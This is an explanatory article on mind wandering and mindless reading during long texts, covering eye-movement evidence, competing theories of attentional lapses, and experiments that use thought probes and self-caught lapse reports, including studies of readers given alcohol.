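# Mind wandering and mindless reading during long texts

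## What mind wandering and mindless reading are

People who read for long stretches sometimes reach the bottom of a page and find that they have taken in none of it. Their eyes moved along every line, but they were thinking about a phone call or a holiday. Psychologists use the term mind wandering for thinking about something unrelated to the current task, which many papers call "task-unrelated thought". Mindless reading is moving the eyes along a text while taking in little or none of its meaning. A lapse is one episode of mind wandering during reading.

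In a doctoral thesis on mindless reading, Schad remarks that people outside psychology seem to recognise the experience widely. Minds also wander during other activities. *Mind-wandering*, Smallwood and Schooler's survey for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, cites studies in which people spent between 25 and 50 per cent of their waking hours on thoughts unrelated to the here and now. Reading is convenient for studying mind wandering because the text is fixed, so the researcher knows what the reader should have been thinking about.

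### What an attentive reader does

A lapse in attention interrupts work that skilled readers do without noticing. This work has roughly three steps, which overlap in time. The sentence "The doctor put the lamp out and felt her way to the stairs" can illustrate them.

The reader first recognises the words, matching each string of letters to a word in memory and calling up its meaning. "Lamp" is easy, but "put" has dozens of senses and the reader cannot yet choose among them. In sentence parsing, the reader then works out which words belong together and who did what to whom. Here the doctor acts on the lamp, though a reader might briefly suppose that she set it outside the door, until "felt her way" rules that out. From the parsed sentence the reader builds or updates a situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes. The model now contains a dark room, a woman crossing it and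 a staircase somewhere near, although the sentence never mentions darkness. If she reads a letter on the landing in the next sentence, a reader with this model will wonder where the light came from, but one who recognised every word without building a model will not.

Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler (2008), in *When attention matters*, argue that attention is essential to building and updating this model. They tested the idea with a detective novella in which the villain uses a pseudonym, so readers had to connect two names to one man. Smallwood (2011), in *Mind‐wandering While Reading*, describes normal reading as an interaction between bottom-up information from the text and top-down processing by the reader. In mindless reading this interaction weakens because the reader attends to inner thoughts and processes less of what they see, a state called perceptual decoupling.

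Decoupling can be partial. Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012) propose that inattention comes in degrees, with deep and weak lapses cutting off different levels of processing, whereas most researchers have treated readers as either attending to the text or not. On their view, a reader might still recognise words, and perhaps parse sentences, without updating the situation model. This would explain why some lapses feel total and others feel only like a vague sense of having lost track of the text.

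### How the eyes move

The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its field of view, so readers move their eyes along a line in quick jumps. They take in text during the pauses between jumps, called fixations, which typically last about a quarter of a second in skilled reading. Readers skip many short, predictable words, such as "the", and identify them from the corner of the eye or guess them from context. They also look back at earlier text, in eye movements called regressions. A reader who had pictured the doctor's lamp on the doorstep might well look back after reaching "felt her way".

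Researchers time these pauses in several ways. First-fixation duration is the length of the first pause on a word. Gaze duration is the total time the eye rests on a word before first leaving it. Total viewing time adds any later returns to the word. The first two measures depend heavily on properties of the word itself, such as how common it is, while total viewing time also reflects whether the word makes sense in context.

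Readers normally look longer at long words and rare words. A long word has more letters to identify, and some may fall outside the area of sharp vision, so the reader often needs a second fixation. A rare word takes longer to find in memory because the reader has met it less often, so "skiff" takes longer to read than "boat", though they are nearly the same length. These delays are expected if the eyes stay on a word until the reader has at least partly processed it.

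Eye-movement researchers have disagreed about whether the eyes do wait in this way. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, describe two kinds of theory. Cognitive-control theories hold that ongoing thought, such as recognising a word, determines or adjusts when the eyes move on. Oculomotor-control theories deny this link and explain eye movements by the limits of vision and of the muscles that move the eyes. Mindless reading can help test these theories because the eyes keep moving while most of the thought stops. Reichle and colleagues found that fixations during lapses were longer and depended less on the length and frequency of words, which favours cognitive-control theories.

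### Awareness and intention

A reader whose mind has wandered remains conscious. The reader may have vivid thoughts about a phone call without recognizing that they have replaced the book. The reader lacks what psychologists call meta-awareness, which is explicit knowledge of what one is currently thinking about. Meta-awareness comes and goes, and it can return abruptly during reading. The article *Meta-awareness* compares that moment to waking up without having been asleep.

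Zoning out is mind wandering without awareness of it, and tuning out is mind wandering with awareness. In the experiment reported in *Going AWOL in the Brain*, participants classified themselves as on-task, tuned out or zoned out at the end of each block of trials. Reichle and colleagues used "zoning out" more broadly. They told readers that it meant realising that they had no idea what they had just read and had been thinking about something else altogether, and asked them to press a key whenever they caught themselves doing it. Readers who pressed the key had by then become aware of the lapse, so rates of "zoning out" from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

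Being aware of mind wandering is different from intending it. Intentional mind wandering is chosen, as when someone bored by a chapter decides to plan dinner while turning the pages. Unintentional mind wandering happens even though the reader is trying to pay attention. A reader can notice an unintentional lapse and still fail to end it at once. A table of mental states in *Where is my mind* (Andrillon, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) lists meta-awareness as present in intentional mind wandering and as either present or absent in spontaneous mind wandering.

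Researchers cannot observe these thoughts directly, so they rely mostly on what readers tell them. A self-caught lapse is one that a reader notices and reports without being asked. Researchers find probe-caught lapses by using thought probes, in which they interrupt readers and ask whether their thoughts were on the text just before the interruption.

Psychologists do not fully agree on what counts as mind wandering. Shelat and Schooler (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, give the usual working definition, a shift of attention to thoughts unrelated to the task. Christoff and colleagues (2016) instead place mind wandering in a family of spontaneous thought that also includes creative thinking and dreaming. If someone plans dinner while reading a book, those thoughts count as mind wandering under the working definition because they are unrelated to the book, but they fit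 poorly with the idea of spontaneous thought because they are orderly and deliberate. The working definition is more practical for studies of reading because readers can usually say whether they were thinking about the text, while few could judge how freely their thoughts were moving.

It still leaves some cases hard to classify. A reader who stops to argue with the author is thinking about the text, so that shouldn't count as a lapse. But a scene in a supermarket may remind the reader of a shopping list, in which case the text itself prompts a thought that leads away from it. Shelat and Schooler describe work in which participants sorted their off-task thoughts by whether something in the task had triggered them. In one study, triggered thoughts were associated with better memory when people had processed the material only shallowly.

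### How the field developed

Psychologists studied daydreaming in general before they studied it in readers. Smallwood and Schooler trace the work to Jerome Singer, Eric Klinger and John Antrobus in the 1960s and early 1970s. Only a handful of researchers continued it into the 1990s, partly because many psychologists still shared the behaviourists' distrust of reports about inner experience.

In 1996 Keith Rayner and Martin Fischer, who studied eye movements, wrote that most readers had probably noticed their minds wandering while their eyes kept moving across the text. They added that this "daydream mode" would be hard to study experimentally. Experimenters cannot make a mind wander on command, and asking people whether they are daydreaming ends the daydream. Like some other researchers of the time, Rayner and Fischer instead replaced every letter of a text with a z and had people pretend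 to read it. Reichle and colleagues point out that two groups of researchers interpreted the results of such experiments in opposite ways, and that it was never clear what people were doing when they pretended to read rows of z's.

In *Zoning out while reading*, Schooler, Reichle and Halpern (2004) asked readers directly about their lapses, combining self-reports with probes. The probes still caught lapses in people who were already watching for them, so researchers could measure the difference between having a thought and knowing that one is having it. Two years later, Smallwood and Schooler reviewed the experimental literature on mind wandering in *The Restless Mind*, and the subject grew quickly afterwards. Brain scanning helped the subject grow, since researchers had by then described the default mode network, a set of regions active when people think about themselves, other people or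 the future.

The Institute of Education Sciences, part of the US Department of Education, lists a project in which researchers asked whether practice in attention reduces zoning out, and whether students who zone out often go on to do worse in college. More recently, Shelat and Schooler have argued that psychologists can no longer treat mind wandering as a simple failure of attention, because it also appears to help with some kinds of memory and learning. They still list reading among the activities it harms.

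### What a lapse is not

Skimming and mindless reading both leave the reader with only part of what the text contains, but skimmers choose what to leave out. They skip lines, slow down at headings or names, and keep their thoughts on the text, usually with a question in mind. Afterwards they know that they skimmed. In mindless reading, the eyes may pass over most of the words, and the reader may not notice the lapse until the bottom of the page.

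Sleepiness is harder to separate, because it is a state of the body that can bring on lapses. A drowsy reader may drift, but so may a wide-awake one, and Andrillon and colleagues list spontaneous mind wandering as possible in both conditions. Brain recordings show that even people who are awake and responsive sometimes have slow waves, typical of sleep, in parts of the brain. Monash Lens' *Mind blanking* (2021), an account of this research, suggests that such "local sleep" could explain a broad range of attentional lapses, and notes that the people tested were neither short of sleep nor suffering from sleep disorders. The suggestion is plausible but rests on an association, and the task tested sustained attention without any reading. Tiredness from long reading raises a separate question, that of time on task, since a person can grow weary of a text without being sleepy.

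In mind blanking, the reader stops thinking about the text without thinking about anything else. Ward and Wegner (2013), in *Mind-blanking*, had 23 people read from the opening chapters of *War and Peace* for 45 minutes. A chime sounded every two to four minutes, and each time the reader answered a yes-or-no question about whether they were in one of three states, which were focused, mind wandering and mind blank. The readers were told beforehand that a blank meant thinking about nothing, while mind wandering meant thinking about something other than the text. They said yes to 49 per cent of the questions about mind wandering and 14 per cent of those about blanking. People who reported more of one did not tend to report more or less of the other, which suggests that they were not using the two labels interchangeably.

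The percentages deserve some caution because the three definitions exclude one another, so the rates of "yes" should add up to about 100 per cent. Including the 59 per cent for focus, they total well over that. Perhaps some readers said yes too easily, or found the states harder to tell apart than the definitions imply. Ward and Wegner also allow that a "blank" may be mind wandering that was too dull to remember. Later evidence strengthens the case that blanks and mind wandering differ. According to Andrillon and colleagues, people performing an attention task felt sleepier and responded more slowly before reporting a blank, but tended to respond faster before reporting mind wandering. Across studies, people report blanks 5 to 20 per cent of the time, and some never report any. Researchers whose probes offer only "on the text" or "off the text" will most likely count blanks as mind wandering.

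Mindless reading differs from paying attention to a text and failing to understand it. A reading specialist named Roller, quoted in the Picayune Item's *Mindless reading is fundamental, too*, said that zoning out is "probably not a whole lot different than not comprehending". She is partly right, since prose that is too hard to follow may drive attention away. But the four students who read *Sense and Sensibility* for Reichle and colleagues answered 81 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, where guessing would have given 25 per cent, and probes still caught them zoning out about 9 per cent of the time. They could follow the novel but sometimes did not. The remedies also differ. Someone baffled by a page of tax law usually knows it and may need an explanation or a dictionary, since rereading often won't help. Someone who was thinking about a holiday may only need to read the page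 again. A comprehension test at the end will not distinguish these readers, because both get the question wrong.

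## Theories of why attention leaves the text

Readers need what psychologists call executive control, the processes by which people keep a goal in mind, resist distraction and direct their thinking. Someone searching a lease to find out who pays for repairs uses it to remember the question and ignore the television. People can do only so much of this at once, and many researchers call this limited capacity "executive resources". They often estimate a person's executive control from working memory capacity, the ability to hold and use information while resisting distraction, which they measure with span tests.

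Most researchers agree that executive control is involved in mind wandering, but they disagree about how. *The effect of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes this dispute as ongoing. On the "executive function use" view, a reader whose mind has wandered is using executive control on something other than the text. On the "executive function failure" view, the reader's mind wandered because executive control failed.

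### Daydreaming as a competing task

The first view, which Smallwood and Schooler proposed in *The restless mind*, is that mind wandering and reading draw on one limited pool of mental resources. Planning a holiday takes much the same mental work as following an argument, because the planner has to remember dates, compare prices and keep out other thoughts. A reader who plans a holiday would therefore have fewer resources left for the text and understand it only superficially. One difficulty is that psychologists usually treat intention as a hallmark of controlled thinking, yet people often start to daydream without meaning to. Smallwood and Schooler answered that people can pursue a goal without being explicitly aware of it, and that a daydreamer is pursuing a goal other than the task.

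This account also explains why daydreamers take in less of what is in front of them. Sights and sounds can interrupt a train of thought, and perceptual decoupling protects it from them. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity support this idea. In the sustained attention to response task, people press a key for each item in a stream but hold back when a rare target appears. When they reported mind wandering, the items produced a smaller P300, an electrical wave that peaks about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Many researchers treat its size as a sign of how many executive resources a person devotes to the stimulus.

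Wong, Willoughby and Machado (2022), in *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective*, call this strong evidence but offer another explanation. The P300 also shrinks when people switch tasks, so a small P300 during mind wandering might reflect competition between two sets of thoughts. Even on the usual interpretation, a smaller P300 shows only that the task received less attention, not that the daydream received the rest.

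A stricter test is to give people a task that uses all their mental resources. If thinking about a holiday needs some of the same resources, such a task should prevent it. The account would be wrong if people's minds wandered just as often during the task.

### Failures of control

McVay and Kane argue that mind wandering results from a failure of executive control. On their account, thoughts about personal concerns are always ready to come to mind, and people need control to keep them out. Robison and Unsworth describe a version called the Control Failure × Concern theory, in which the amount of mind wandering depends jointly on how well people keep their current goal active and how pressing their concerns are. A reader waiting for a hospital to ring with test results may need a good deal of control to finish an otherwise easy page. Because the theory treats mind wandering as a failure of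 control, and therefore involuntary, it doesn't obviously cover a reader who decides to plan dinner during a dull chapter.

The theory implies that people with weaker control should mind-wander more, and studies of young adults have mostly found this. *Conducting the Train of Thought* (McVay and Kane, 2009) examined the relation in the same key-pressing task. A later meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, also linked lower working memory capacity to more mind wandering. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) report more of it too. In one study, the severity of ADHD symptoms was related to spontaneous but not deliberate mind wandering, as a theory of failed control would suggest.

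However, the link with working memory is weak. *Why does the mind wander?* quotes Kane and McVay's own estimate that working memory capacity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much people's thoughts leave the task. Smallwood and Schooler (2015) point out in *The Science of Mind Wandering* that the cause might also run the other way. Someone whose mind wanders during a span test will get a low score, and the researcher may mistake this for poor control.

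Findings on aging are a bigger problem for the theory. Executive control generally declines with age, so older adults should mind-wander more than young ones, but a meta-analysis of 21 studies found that they report less mind wandering. People with early-stage Alzheimer's disease also reported fewer off-task thoughts than healthy people of the same age. Some researchers suspected that older people report their thoughts less accurately. However, Wong and colleagues cite studies in which older adults' reports of mind wandering coincided with worse performance and distinctive eye movements, as would be expected if the reports were accurate.

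The version with personal concerns may fit this evidence better, since older adults also tend to report fewer concerns and more motivation to do the task. Wong and colleagues prefer instead to explain mind wandering as a switch from one mental set to another, like changing from adding numbers to sorting words. They suggest that older people's minds wander less because they switch less readily. When they wrote, they knew of no study that had directly tested the role of this flexibility.

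The failed-control and decoupling theories predict different responses to a distraction such as a barking dog. If control has failed, a reader should hear the dog as well as before or better, because control was what kept the noise out. If the reader has decoupled from the outside world to protect a daydream, the bark should register less. *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind*, a review of how the brain responds to sights and sounds during mind wandering, supports decoupling but leaves it uncertain whether the daydream itself causes the weaker response. Smallwood and Schooler also cite a study in which the people whose minds wandered most showed the weakest brain responses to distracting stimuli, though they note conflicting findings.

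### Starting a lapse and staying in it

Smallwood later suggested that the two theories might describe different stages of a lapse. A failure of control could let the mind wander, and executive resources could then keep the new train of thought going. *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams* supports this division, arguing that decoupling concerns only how a train of thought continues and so complements theories of how mind wandering starts. Researchers can test Smallwood's proposal by checking whether people with poor control have more frequent lapses and people with pressing concerns have longer ones, as it predicts.

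Wong and colleagues know of one attempt to measure the stages separately, in which Voss and colleagues combined self-caught and probe-caught lapses to estimate how long people stayed focused before their minds wandered, and how long they then wandered before noticing. People with higher working memory capacity stayed focused for longer, but their lapses did not differ in length from other people's. This supports the idea of two stages, but it is less clear that it supports a second stage that uses executive resources, because people with more of those resources might have been expected to daydream for longer. Perhaps they could have done so, but also noticed sooner. The estimates also assume that people return to the task only by noticing that they have left it. If a reader drifts away, drifts back without noticing and drifts away again, the method counts this as one long lapse.

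### Control that weakens with time

Neither theory alone explains why people attend less well after an hour than after five minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have mostly studied it in monotonous work such as watching a gauge. One explanation is that monotony makes people increasingly preoccupied with their own thoughts. Another is that the work uses up the mental resources it requires. Thomson, Besner and Smilek reviewed the research in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* and concluded that neither explanation was enough.

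The resource-control account combines the two theories of mind wandering. A person's total attentional resources stay constant, but people by default devote them to their own thoughts and need executive control to keep them on the task. Control weakens over time as motivation and effort decline, so a growing share goes to mind wandering. Suppose a reader has 100 units of resources and a legal contract requires 60. At first the reader keeps 90 units on the contract and understands it. An hour later only 50 remain on it, and the reader starts to miss clauses, though the total is still 100. The same reader could still follow a newspaper story that requires 30.

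Thomson, Besner and Smilek's account, in which resources shift from the task to mind wandering, would fail if people's performance declined over an hour while their off-task thoughts stayed level. That result would favour the view, described by Helton and Russell (2015), that the executive resources themselves decline. Several studies have found that performance worsens and reports of mind wandering increase with time, which fits the first account.

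Findings from older adults also fit this account poorly. In a study that Wong and colleagues describe, healthy older adults did a visual working memory task in six blocks, the first of which lasted 15 minutes. They reported about as many lapses in the last block as in the first, and they performed better. Wong and colleagues argue that people with weaker control should have got worse. But the account concerns how fast control weakens, and a motivated person might maintain control for longer. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

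### Weighing the text against other thoughts

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, start from the fact that people can use executive control for only a few things at once. Using it to read a report therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use for it. People feel this cost as effort, and the feeling prompts them to do less of the task. Kurzban and colleagues reject the idea that mental work drains a physical resource.

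Readers can daydream at any moment and enjoy it immediately, so daydreaming is nearly always an alternative to reading. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated working day, argues that people give up more to do a difficult task than an easy one because they can't daydream during it. If the reward is fixed, the tradeoff between the reward and what they give up also gets worse as time passes, and people withdraw their effort. A person paid a flat fee to read a 40-page report may find page 30 much more tiring than page 3, even though they are still just as able to read it.

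On this model, raising the reward should restore attention quickly. If a drained resource caused the lapses, an unexpected bonus for page 31 should do little for a reader who has had no rest. Evidence that large rewards reliably fail to help readers who can still understand the text would count against the model. Lapses caused by sleep loss would not, because *Feeling the force* distinguishes fatigue from lack of sleep from motivational fatigue.

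The obvious weakness of the model is that researchers cannot observe the value of a daydream. Inferring that it was worth more because the reader chose it is circular, so researchers have to set or measure the rewards beforehand. *When do we experience effort?* argues on philosophical grounds against a different part of the model, the treatment of the feeling of effort as a signal of costs. Even if that argument succeeds, readers might still turn to whatever seems more worthwhile.

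### Where the predictions differ

The table gives each theory's predictions for reading. Several entries are inferences from the mechanism rather than claims that its proponents have made.

| Theory | Harder text | More time on task | Higher working memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive resource | Fewer lapses, because less is left over | Little change, unless practice makes the task easier | More lapses in easy texts |
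| Executive failure | More lapses when the text overloads control | More lapses if control tires | Fewer lapses |
| Resource-control | Comprehension suffers sooner, because the text needs a larger share | More lapses | Fewer lapses, or later ones |
| Opportunity cost | More lapses, unless the text is worth the extra effort | More lapses if the reward stays the same | No clear prediction |

The theories differ most in their predictions about difficult texts. Under the executive-resource account, readers' minds should wander less during a hard text because reading it uses the resources that mind wandering needs. But a reader who finds a text impossible may stop trying, which leaves plenty of resources for mind wandering. Experiments with difficult texts are therefore informative only if the readers kept trying.

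The relationship between working memory capacity and mind wandering may depend on how demanding the task is, which could explain results that seem contradictory. *Why does the mind wander?* notes that people with greater capacity tend to have fewer off-task thoughts during demanding tasks. In some undemanding tasks, they have reported more. Better control of attention could help them stay focused on a demanding task, while spare capacity could let them think about something else during an easy one.

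Time on task is the weakest of these tests because three of the four theories can explain why lapses increase. Researchers also have to change something else, such as the reward. Hawkins, Mittner and colleagues (2022), in *Self-reported mind wandering reflects executive control and selective attention*, argue that the usual descriptive analyses are also poor at telling theories apart. They built a mathematical model that accounts for both people's reports of mind wandering and their task performance, and used it to compare six explanations of why performance suffers. They found that executive control and selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters for the task, both play a part.

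### How a lapse spoils comprehension

The cascade model of inattention, which Smallwood set out in 2011, describes what happens to reading once attention has left the text. In this model, a lapse first weakens the processing of sensory input, which then impairs the later stages of reading that depend on it.

A text might say that a doctor put the lamp out and felt her way to the stairs. A reader whose mind has wandered looks at "lamp" and "put" but recognises them only weakly, and so does not work out what the doctor did to the lamp. The room therefore stays lit in the reader's situation model. Even if the lapse lasts only one sentence, the reader will understand the following sentences using this outdated model.

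Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite studies in which mind wandering impaired each of these stages, from identifying words to making inferences about a story. They also found that during lapses, word length and frequency had less influence on which words readers skipped, as the model implies. But impairment at every stage does not establish that the problem starts with identifying words, since a lapse might disrupt several stages directly.

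A better test is to look for readers who still respond normally to individual words but fail to notice that the text has stopped making sense. If lapses always start at the earliest stage of processing, there should be no such readers. Schad and colleagues expect to find them, because their levels of inattention hypothesis allows a lapse to start at a later stage and affect only that stage and the ones after it.

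## What readers report: thought probes and self-caught lapses

To test a theory of mind wandering, researchers need to know when a reader's attention was off the text. Eye movements and test scores can suggest when this happens, but most of the evidence comes from lapses that readers notice themselves (self-caught) or report when a probe interrupts them (probe-caught). Some experiments collect both kinds of report to find out how often readers mind-wander without knowing it.

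### How an experiment runs

*Lost in the Sauce* (Sayette, Reichle and Schooler, 2009) describes the combined procedure in detail. The study was about alcohol, but its reading task would suit almost any experiment on lapses. Fifty-four men who had not read *War and Peace* had 30 minutes to read up to 34 pages of it on a computer. Each page held about 22 lines, and the men pressed one key to go forward and another to go back.

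Before starting, the men read much the same description of zoning out that Reichle and colleagues gave their readers. By that description, a reader who zones out has lost track of the text and is also thinking about something else, so losing track of Tolstoy's characters does not count on its own. The men were to press a key labelled "ZO" whenever they caught themselves zoning out, and each press counted as one self-caught lapse.

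The computer also interrupted the men with a tone and the question "Were you zoning out?", which they answered yes or no. A yes counted as a probe-caught lapse. Each probe came at a random time between two and four minutes after the previous probe or key press. After every lapse, whether self-caught or probe-caught, the computer asked what they had been thinking about. They could then reread.

Researchers count self-caught lapses, but they divide probe-caught lapses by the number of probes, because that number varies between readers. In this design, each key press restarts the timer for the next probe, so readers who often catch themselves receive fewer probes. A reader who says yes to two of four probes has a rate of 50 per cent, while one who says yes to two of eight has a rate of 25 per cent.

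Restarting the clock also meant that no probe could arrive in the first two minutes after an interruption, so the rate describes only reading that had gone undisturbed for at least that long. If interruptions bring people back to the text, as seems likely, the rate somewhat overstates how much of the whole session they spent mind wandering.

Probes also give only a rough measure of any one person's mind wandering. If a reader's mind is off the text 20 per cent of the time, the chance that six randomly timed probes all miss the lapses is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so roughly one such reader in four would appear never to lapse. This has little effect on the average of a large group, but it makes it much harder to identify which readers lapse most.

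### Counting lapses in *War and Peace*

In a 2004 experiment, Schooler and colleagues had students read the opening of *War and Peace* for 45 minutes. Some reported only the lapses they caught themselves, while others also answered probes. The researchers asked students who reported a lapse whether they had known they were zoning out before reporting it.

On average, the students caught their own minds wandering 5.4 times, or about once every eight minutes. According to *Meandering Brain, Wandering Mind*, a chapter of a popular book on the subject, they also answered six randomly timed probes, and their minds were wandering at an average of 1.2 of these. So at about one probe in five, a student's mind had wandered and the student had not yet reported it.

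This rate should have been close to zero if people always knew when their minds were wandering, because the students would have pressed the key before the probe arrived. A few may have noticed the lapse but not yet pressed the key, or decided not to bother. But when Schooler and colleagues asked, students often said they had been unaware of zoning out, particularly when a probe had caught them.

The 5.4 self-caught lapses can't be converted into a share of time, because they are a count of events and nobody knows how long each one lasted. If they lasted 30 seconds each, they took up 2.7 minutes, or 6 per cent of the session, but at two minutes each they took up 10.8 minutes, or 24 per cent. The count also leaves out every lapse that ended without the reader noticing. The share of randomly timed probes that catch a lapse does estimate the share of time spent in lapses, however many there were,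 because a long lapse is more likely than a short one to be under way when a probe arrives.

For the same reason, adding 1.2 to 5.4 does not give the total number of lapses. The probes sampled only six moments in 45 minutes and missed whatever happened between them. But the two figures can be used to estimate how long lapses lasted. Catching 1.2 lapses in six probes implies that readers' minds wandered about 20 per cent of the time, or nine minutes. If every lapse had ended with a key press, the 5.4 lapses would have lasted 100 seconds each on average. If some ended unnoticed, there were more lapses and they were shorter on average.

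The 20 per cent rate is uncertain. *How Much Do You 'Zone Out' While Reading?*, by Dean, cites the chapter for the 5.4 self-caught lapses but gives 13 per cent as the rate at which the probes caught students zoning out. If the probes caught 1.2 lapses, a 13 per cent rate would require about nine probes rather than six. Nine is quite possible in 45 minutes, since the men in the alcohol experiment answered nearly seven in under 25. Depending on which rate is right, the students were off the text and had not reported it at between about an eighth and a fifth of the moments sampled.

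Dean also lists what the students said they had been thinking about. School-related topics came up in 27 per cent of reports, fantasies in 19 per cent and the students themselves in 11 per cent. Less than 3 per cent concerned the text. In 18 per cent, the students said they had been thinking about nothing, which sounds more like mind blanking than mind wandering.

### Zoning out and tuning out

Probes can also measure awareness by letting people answer that they were on task, tuned out (aware of the lapse) or zoned out (unaware of it). This takes only one method, but people have to remember both what they were thinking and whether they knew they were thinking it, just after the probe has made them aware of it.

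If mind wandering with awareness differs from mind wandering without it, the two should affect performance differently. Smallwood, McSpadden and Schooler (2007), in *The lights are on but no one's home*, tested this with a task in which people had to take in words and hold back their response when a target appeared. People who were mind wandering without awareness responded faster and more often failed to hold back. They seem to have been pressing the key out of habit, without checking what was on the screen.

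In an experiment by Christoff, Schooler and others, people did the sustained attention to response task while lying in a brain scanner. Discover (2019) reports that they said their minds were wandering at 43 per cent of the probes, and that in nearly half of these cases they had not known it until someone asked. The brain regions active during mind wandering were more active when people were unaware of it. *Meta-awareness* reports that errors on a simple vigilance task were associated with zoning out (mind wandering without awareness) but not with tuning out (mind wandering with awareness).

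These findings fit the idea that noticing a lapse limits the harm, perhaps because people who know their attention has drifted can divide it better or go back for what they missed. But the most harmful lapses may also be the deepest and hardest to notice, in which case awareness would only be a sign of a mild lapse. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they compare lapses as they happened to occur.

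Awareness can also change during a lapse. Seli, Ralph and colleagues (2017), in *Intentionality and meta-awareness of mind wandering*, point out that someone may start to daydream on purpose and become so absorbed that they forget they are doing it. They conclude that awareness and intention are distinct. A probe records only a person's state when it appears.

### Readers who had been drinking

Sayette and colleagues tried to change awareness experimentally. They randomly assigned half of the 54 men to drink vodka and cranberry juice, and the rest to drink flat tonic water and juice from a glass smeared with vodka. All the men, including those in the placebo group, said afterwards that they had drunk at least an ounce of vodka. Just before reading, the drinkers had an average blood alcohol concentration of 0.067 per cent. The researchers excluded four men who had understood very little of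 the text, leaving 25 in each group.

| Average per reader | Placebo | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Probes answered | 6.80 | 6.60 |
| Probe-caught lapses | 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Share of probes that caught a lapse | 12% | 25% |
| Self-caught lapses | 1.48 | 1.24 |

Probes caught the drinkers mind wandering 2.09 times as often as the other men, but the drinkers did not catch themselves more often. Sayette and colleagues reasoned that if the drinkers had been as good at noticing lapses, their self-caught lapses would have been higher by the same ratio. The other men caught themselves 1.48 times on average, so the drinkers should have averaged 3.09. They averaged only 1.24, significantly fewer than expected. Sayette and colleagues concluded that alcohol both increases mind wandering and makes people less likely to notice it.

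Drunk readers reported no more lapses than sober readers without being prompted, even though they had more to report. Discover wrote that they reported less mind wandering, but the difference between 1.24 and 1.48 was not significant.

The expected figure of 3.09 assumes that the ratio of 2.09 is exact, although it comes from only 19 probe-caught lapses in the placebo group and 38 in the alcohol group. It also assumes that twice as much time spent mind wandering means twice as many lapses to notice. If alcohol only made people slower to notice their lapses, each lapse would last longer, so probes would catch more of them, while readers would eventually catch about the same number themselves. The table shows roughly that pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alcohol impairs noticing, and weaker evidence that it also makes minds wander more often.

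The same researchers later repeated the experiment with smokers, some of whom had gone without nicotine. When probed, the smokers who craved a cigarette were mind wandering more than three times as often as the others. As with alcohol, they caught fewer of their own lapses than this rate would predict.

A newer experiment complicates the result for drinkers. In *Effects of Acute Alcohol Intoxication on Mind-Wandering and Related Attentional States*, David, Heck and colleagues gave 22 people alcohol and 22 a placebo, and had them do two memory tasks. When probed, participants chose from five answers: on task, thinking about the task itself, distracted by something outside, mind wandering and mind blank. Alcohol did not significantly change how often people reported mind wandering, but it did increase thoughts about the task, such as worries about how well it was going.

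David and colleagues suggest that their finer categories explain the difference from earlier work. If a man is thinking "I'm too drunk for this", neither answer to a yes-or-no question about mind wandering fits, and he might well say yes. But there are other possible explanations. Their results are preliminary, a null result from 44 people does not rule out a moderate effect, and people have less opportunity to daydream during a memory task than while reading a long novel.

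### How people arrive at an answer

Researchers can't check a report of mind wandering against the thought itself, so they check whether reports coincide with changes that mind wandering should cause. They often do, and reported lapses are accompanied by longer fixations and weaker brain responses. In the scanner experiment, brain activity before reported mind wandering also resembled activity before mistakes. Fatigue or boredom might cause both the reports and some of these changes, but it would be odd for reports unrelated to people's thoughts to match so many other measures.

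The match between reports and performance is not perfect, however. Sayette and colleagues found no significant relationship between lapses and comprehension in either group, though with 25 readers per group and fewer than seven probes per reader, they could easily have missed one. Even a close match does not show that people answer by looking back at their thoughts, because they might instead judge by how well they are doing. Someone who has just made a mistake could infer that their mind must have been elsewhere, and the mistake would then have led to the report.

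In *Explaining Mind Wandering Reports*, Farley (2019) gave people feedback on their performance in a letter-detection task. People who overestimated their performance reported being more focused when the feedback agreed with their estimate, and people who underestimated it reported being less focused when the feedback agreed. In a second experiment, giving people examples of either the benefits or the costs of mind wandering after the instructions changed their reports, at least in the first block of trials. In a third, Farley asked people what they had considered when answering, and they fell into two groups that drew on different amounts of information.

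Farley concludes that people construct their reports from several sources of information, only one of which is their memory of a thought. This matters most for research that uses reports to explain errors. If people partly infer their lapses from their errors, the two will be correlated even when lapses did not cause the errors. It is less of a problem for reading research, because people reading a novel get little feedback and seldom learn until later, if at all, that they misunderstood a page. But they do notice when they remember nothing from a page, and may infer a lapse from that.

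Doubts about self-report are much older than research on mind wandering. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people cannot observe the mental processes behind their behaviour, and that when asked why they did something, they offer a plausible theory. Farley answers that thought probes give people the easier task of reporting what was in their minds a moment ago. Nisbett and Wilson's argument largely doesn't apply to such reports, but it would apply if readers were asked why their minds had wandered.

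In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that reports are data like any other, and that researchers have to work out how people produce them. On their account, people can report what they attended to at the time, and tend to fill in the rest by inference without realising it. This suggests that "I was thinking about my sister's wedding" is a more trustworthy answer than "I didn't know my mind had wandered", because a reader can't have attended to the absence of a thought. The evidence that distinguishes zoning out from tuning out therefore rests on the less trustworthy kind of report, though the combined method offers a partial check, since a missing key press doesn't depend on memory.

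Asking readers about lapses can also change how they read. Readers who know that they must watch for lapses may read more attentively than usual, and each probe reminds them to. Or they may read less well, because they are monitoring their own thoughts as well as the text. Researchers have found that thinking aloud, a related method, makes people slower and less accurate at solving problems. Probes probably disturb people less, because they ask for a quick answer with no explanation, but we still can't tell from this how people read when nobody interrupts them.

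### The wording and timing of probes

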